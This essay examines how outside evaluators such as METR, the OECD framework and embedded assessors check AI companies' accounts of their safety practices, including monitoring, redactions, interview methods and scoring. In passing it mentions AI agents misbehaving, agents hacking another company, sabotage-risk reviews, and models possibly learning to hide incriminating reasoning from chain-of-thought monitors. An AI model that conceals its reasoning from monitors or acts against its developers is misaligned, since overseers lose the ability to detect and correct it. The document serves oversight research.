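METR, an independent research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, gave companies much more control over what readers would learn than the Future of Life Institute did. It sent a questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot assessment covering mid-February to mid-March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally,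 and how fast the technology was improving. METR also got access to the companies' most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that companies described their monitoring systems and privately reported incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved. The Future of Life Institute's instructions would have required companies to leave out most of this information.

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public details METR could use in a public report on the industry as a whole. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

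Companies could also have details removed or made anonymous. METR mentioned a removal in the public report only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. This rule is reasonable for a report on overall risk but unsuitable for comparing companies. If only one of the four let staff use a new model before anyone had tested its hacking ability, that would be the most important finding in a comparison. But it might not affect METR's conclusion about the industry, so the company could have it removed without METR telling readers.

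Companies could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, as long as they had not yet approved the use of their information. This can distort even a simple count. If three of five companies have a certain safeguard and one of the other two drops out, readers will learn that three of four have it. The Future of Life Institute at least names the companies that didn't answer.

METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says this influenced both the silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite "salient comparisons" between companies on capabilities or safety. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR may therefore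 have some of the best material for comparing the four companies, but also good reason not to publish a comparison.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have published a second round covering several companies. Two assessments it published that autumn covered only Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could again redact confidential information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any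 findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also interviewed Anthropic staff for the 11-week investigation published the same day, which The Indian Express describes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR and Anthropic therefore worked under at least three sets of terms within a year. If a second round covers all four companies, METR should offer them all the same terms, ideally those used in the first round. Otherwise a company could seem to have changed its practices when it has only changed what it allows METR to say about them.

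### The OECD's open questions

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, manages a voluntary reporting framework for AI companies, based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* mentions a pilot with 20 organisations in ten countries and notes that taking part is not a certification.

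*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first reporting cycle, describes the framework's 39 questions. Its seven sections cover how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it publishes about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and how it tries to benefit society. Respondents are expected to explain their methods and policies, not just answer yes or no. One stated purpose of the framework is to make risk measures comparable.

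The OECD published the first 19 reports in May 2025, and by late November there were 24. OECD (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the respondents, along with NTT, Fujitsu and Salesforce. Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen were large enterprises, but three had fewer than ten employees.

Bogen and colleagues found the reports very uneven. The shortest was 9 pages and the longest 60, or about a quarter of a page per question compared with a page and a half. About a third of the organisations referred readers to their own earlier answers instead of answering each question separately, and a third linked extensively to other documents. Several marked some questions as "not applicable".

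The organisations' answers also differed in scope. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of systems they deploy, while the rest took other approaches. Suppose one company writes that it tests all its models for dangerous capabilities before release, and another describes the tests it ran on its newest model. The second will probably sound more thorough because it can give details, but the first may have made the larger commitment.

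This flexibility was deliberate. A telecommunications company that uses someone else's model can't sensibly answer questions about training one, and strict questions might have kept it from taking part. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that the open format made participation easier and that filling in the report helped some organisations coordinate internally, but they conclude that the format also limits comparison. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a second version designed to attract a wider range of organisations. That should bring in more reports, but it will probably make comparison harder unless frontier developers get some separate, narrower questions.

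Researchers can still use the reports to see what kinds of practices exist. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) did this for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, using 20 submissions from different sectors and countries. This is a reasonable use of open answers and of explorative interviews, but it can't show that one developer does less than another.

The respondents may not want a closer comparison. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Companies may fear getting a low score because their report is short rather than because their practices are weak. This concern is fair because the reports vary so much in length, but standardising the questions would partly address it.

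### Publication against disclosure

Anyone can compare public answers, challenge them or find mistakes in them, but companies will leave out anything they consider confidential and may present the rest favorably. For example, a developer might say publicly that it requires safety tests before internal use, but it would be much less likely to say that engineers ignored this rule for its latest model. In private answers, a company can describe an incident, an unreleased model or a rule that it broke, but readers may never learn which company it was.

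More access does not always mean that readers learn more. METR had far more information for its November work on Anthropic than for its October review, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk were redacted.

The three projects had different topics and purposes, so they can suggest such a trade-off but not prove it. The OECD's experience suggests that publishing answers to broad questions does not make them comparable. METR was reluctant to compare companies partly because of confidentiality and partly because it wanted them to keep cooperating. A regulator with the power to demand answers would not depend on voluntary cooperation, so it could publish a ranking while keeping the details secret.

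Without that power, a researcher can still share some of what confidentiality would otherwise hide by publishing aggregate findings. METR did this when it drew conclusions about the industry from private information. Such findings are more useful if the researcher repeats the study. If two of five developers had finished their safety tests before staff got wide access to the latest model, and four of the same five had done so a year later, readers would know that the industry had improved. The comparison would mean much less if a company could drop out between the two rounds without readers being told.

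The researcher could recover a little more by scoring every company on the same grid, telling each one its own score and the reasons for it, and publishing the scores without names. If the scores were 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, readers would see how far apart the companies are, and the company with a 0 would learn that it is last. Its safety staff could take that result to their managers, who might ignore the same criticism if they thought every rival had the same problem.

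However, private scores may not stay private. The company with a 4 has a reason to announce it. Readers would then expect an average of 1.75 from the other four, so the company with a 3 would benefit from announcing its score too. Once the companies with a 2 follow, readers can work out which company got the 0. This would give readers the comparison they wanted, but a company that expects a low score might refuse to take part for this reason. The researcher should therefore settle before the study whether companies may publish their own scores.

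She could also ask each company about the same practice twice, once for publication and once in confidence. She would ask publicly whether a written rule requires safety tests before wide internal use, then ask confidentially what happened with the latest model. If the two answers conflict at two of the five companies, she can publish that number without naming them. Readers would then know not to take the public answers as a description of what companies do, though they still wouldn't know which companies had broken their own rule.

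## Checking accounts against documents, demonstrations and systems

The Future of Life Institute could not verify companies' answers to its questionnaire, and an interviewer cannot verify an account either without checking it against something else. Suppose an engineer says that software monitors her company's AI agents and that a person reviews every alert within a day. A researcher could check this in five ways.

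| Compare the account with | What this can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A second informant | Whether two people's accounts are consistent | A reviewer also says "within a day" |
| A document | Whether the company has such a rule | The monitoring policy sets a limit of one day |
| A dated record | Whether staff followed the rule | A log gives the time of each alert and each review |
| A demonstration | Whether the procedure exists | A reviewer opens an alert and shows how she deals with it |
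| The system itself | Whether the procedure works | An evaluator imitates forbidden behaviour to see if an alert appears |

A company's policy may conflict with its log, for example if the policy requires staff to review alerts within a day and the log shows that reviews usually take three. The log may also show that staff reviewed every alert on time even though the software misses most misbehaviour, because the log lists only what the software caught. In a demonstration, the company chooses the alert and the reviewer. An evaluator with direct access to the system learns only how it handles the kinds of misbehaviour she thought to test. If reviewers close alerts without reading them, the log will show no problem, and the researcher may find out only by talking to a reviewer.

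If the company picks ten alerts from a log of 200, it may pick the ten it handled best. Ten alerts chosen at random would be better evidence, but still weak. If reviewers had missed the deadline for 50 of the 200, all ten would still have been reviewed on time in about one random sample out of twenty.

### METR's list of assurances

METR, an outside organisation, combined several of these checks in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report covered the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions and so contribute to a catastrophe. METR began its official review of the argument on 20 August 2025 and published the result on 28 October. It received the unredacted report and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team.

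METR also sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions that it expected its own judgement to depend on. One was that Anthropic had told METR about any unusual feature that would substantially affect the model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR published the list but not the answers. Such a list makes the desired answer obvious, as the Future of Life Institute's multiple-choice questions did, but it also commits the company to precise statements that someone can later show to be wrong.

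METR then asked for more detail in five areas, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. Anthropic answered some questions in writing and others in calls with staff.

A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Models like Claude can write out their reasoning before they respond, and monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first called this training pressure negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.

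METR does not explain the mistake, and nothing in its account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead. The person who gave the first answer may not have known exactly what colleagues had done during training. A second informant with the same mistaken belief would have made the error look well supported. An interviewer can guard against this by asking "How do you know?" and "Who could look that up?", then giving the informant a week to find out.

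METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose beliefs did not substantially conflict with the company's answers, which is very weak support for ten assumptions.

METR had also asked Anthropic to make its answers available to employees. Sharing them lets staff spot errors, but anyone who has read the official answers can no longer give an independent account. A researcher who wants both checks should therefore interview staff before the answers are shared.

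METR had to take some of Anthropic's answers on trust. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computation separated one model from the next. Its only evidence on whistleblowing was the company's statement that nobody had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage.

### More questions, but all to the company

METR followed a faster procedure for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed a report about a newer model. METR began on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and received a revised report on 3 March. It asked about more than two dozen points, some of which took several exchanges to settle. METR could talk to Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the draft, but it mentions no separate interviews in its account of the process. It therefore had more answers than in 2025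 but fewer ways to tell whether Anthropic was mistaken.

The questions still produced information that Anthropic's report did not contain. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for bad incentives in its training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. It also admitted that one experiment had methodological problems, which made METR slightly less worried about that experiment's result and slightly more suspicious of the others. An interviewer comparing companies is likely to react the same way, even though a company that admits no such problems may have just as many.

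METR dropped or softened several objections because of private answers, which readers cannot assess, but it marked where this had happened. It also published reviews of both drafts and listed the objections it had removed after the revision, two significant and six minor. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated version, for a review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting. This practice is worth copying because, without it, differences between companies in the number of unresolved objections might reflect how long each had to revise its report.

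Anthropic asked 16 employees whether its model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them believed it could. But at first, three had called it likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. In the 2026 review, METR warned that the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

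Those five may have misunderstood the question, in which case the follow-up improved the data. But some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it too. A researcher who rechecks only surprising answers will correct errors in one direction and leave the rest. She should ask everyone the same follow-up, or a random sample if she lacks the time.

### What published documents show on their own

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, quoting the relevant passage and explaining the score. OpenAI, for example, received 75% for being open about its governance. Two researchers did the first scoring and two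 others reviewed it.

In the study's latest version, from March 2026, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 51%. The team graded the framework Anthropic published in May 2025, not its February 2026 rewrite. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

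Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices and sparse documentation may score lower than one with weaker practices and better documentation. A company can also break a promise that earned it points. xAI, for example, released a model without the public report on test results that its framework had led readers to expect. A company could even score well for setting danger thresholds that are far too high, since the scores are based only on the text.

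The choice of documents also affects the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% on their frameworks alone. The Future of Life Institute, which considers much more than frameworks, rated Google DeepMind above Meta.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched more widely, through blog posts, technical reports and policies that 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They scored each company 1 or 0 on 30 indicators, where 0 means only that they found no sufficient public evidence. The average score was 53%, but it was 17% for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eleven companies scored 0% there. Some may have weak security, but a company with good security also has reason not to describe it. These zeros could therefore fall under either of two codes for missing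 answers, "no such routine" or "may not say".

An interviewer can use such zeros to decide what to ask. For instance, seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, so she could ask someone at each of those companies whether any colleagues independently check that staff follow the framework, and when they last did.

### Staff, documents and infrastructure

Evaluators with employee-like access to a developer can in principle make all five kinds of check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes three channels they could use to gather evidence: staff, documents and infrastructure, meaning the company's internal systems. Evaluators can interview staff, watch demonstrations and attend meetings. They can read incident logs, test results and board minutes. They can also run their own tests on monitoring software and unreleased models. The paper recommends combining the three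 channels so that evaluators can check evidence from each against the others. Direct testing has already found weaknesses that were not evident without inside access.

But an evaluator's presence can change what she sees. The paper warns that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places where she can't observe them. If a company knows when she is coming, it can also choose which documents she sees and influence how its staff behave. Inspectors of nuclear sites, drug factories and restaurants make unannounced visits for this reason. Such visits would be harder to arrange at an AI developer, because the company may first have to vet the evaluators and give them laptops.

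The paper favors having evaluators present continuously, which seems right for anyone studying routines, because staff can rehearse for a week but would struggle to keep it up for a year. But evaluators may become friendly with the people they assess, so the paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review their findings.

Working on site does not guarantee investigators direct access to a developer's models and data. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, investigating how its agents had hacked another company. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Developers also have a legal reason to withhold documents, because a court may be able to order their disclosure once an outsider has them.

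### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed so far

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving it. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

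METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have an outsider's judgement as well as the company's, but they cannot check how METR reached it.

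OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain type, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

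Critics doubt that this amounts to employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

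Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of quietly retreating from its promise. He knows the subject well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, but his dismissal also gives him reason to be angry.

The rule about unapproved employees is the most damaging for anyone checking OpenAI's account. The employees most likely to contradict that account are those OpenAI would not have put forward, and they can't speak to the assessors without OpenAI finding out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another term of Apollo's agreement, under which Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. It is reasonable not to print one person's remark as fact, but a company should not be able to decide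 whether its own employee was right. The effect of this term will depend largely on whether Apollo can see enough documents and systems to confirm such remarks itself. Apollo may at least explain publicly the conditions it worked under.

METR now works at both companies and could ask staff at each the same questions, but differences between its reports may still come from the contracts.

### What an outside interviewer can still check

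An academic without access to a developer's systems can still check accounts against the developer's published rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) expects managers to escalate issues promptly through set reporting channels. If a manager tells an interviewer that her team settles most concerns itself, the interviewer can ask which concerns she passes on and when she last did so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally. An interviewer could ask which internal models the framework covered in the past year.

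Interviewers can also check accounts against public dates. If an engineer says she tested the final version for ten days before its public release, and a colleague says training ended six days before the release, at least one of them is wrong or they mean different versions. The interviewer can also ask informants to look up a date in their own calendars. She doesn't see the calendar, but a date read from it is more reliable than one from memory. With the company's permission, an informant could show her the blank form for a release review, or go through the procedure with an invented model. This would show that the procedure exists without revealing anything about a real release.

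The most useful part of METR's procedure doesn't require access to developers' systems. A researcher could ask each developer to confirm the same few statements in writing, such as "No more than a hundred employees could use our latest model before its safety tests were complete." She could then interview several employees who have not seen the reply, compare their accounts with it, and ask the company to investigate any contradiction without revealing who said what.

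Developers are harder to compare when their accounts have not been checked equally. Suppose developers A and B both score 2 on the grid for approving new models, because informants at each say that someone saw the test results and approved the latest model before wide use began. Only A then lets the researcher see its approval log, which shows that wide use began three days before the approval, so A's score falls to 0. If the researcher ranks B above A, she penalises A for opening its log, and other developers will be less willing to open theirs. She should publish A's score as checked and B's as unchecked, and not rank the two until B shows her its own log.
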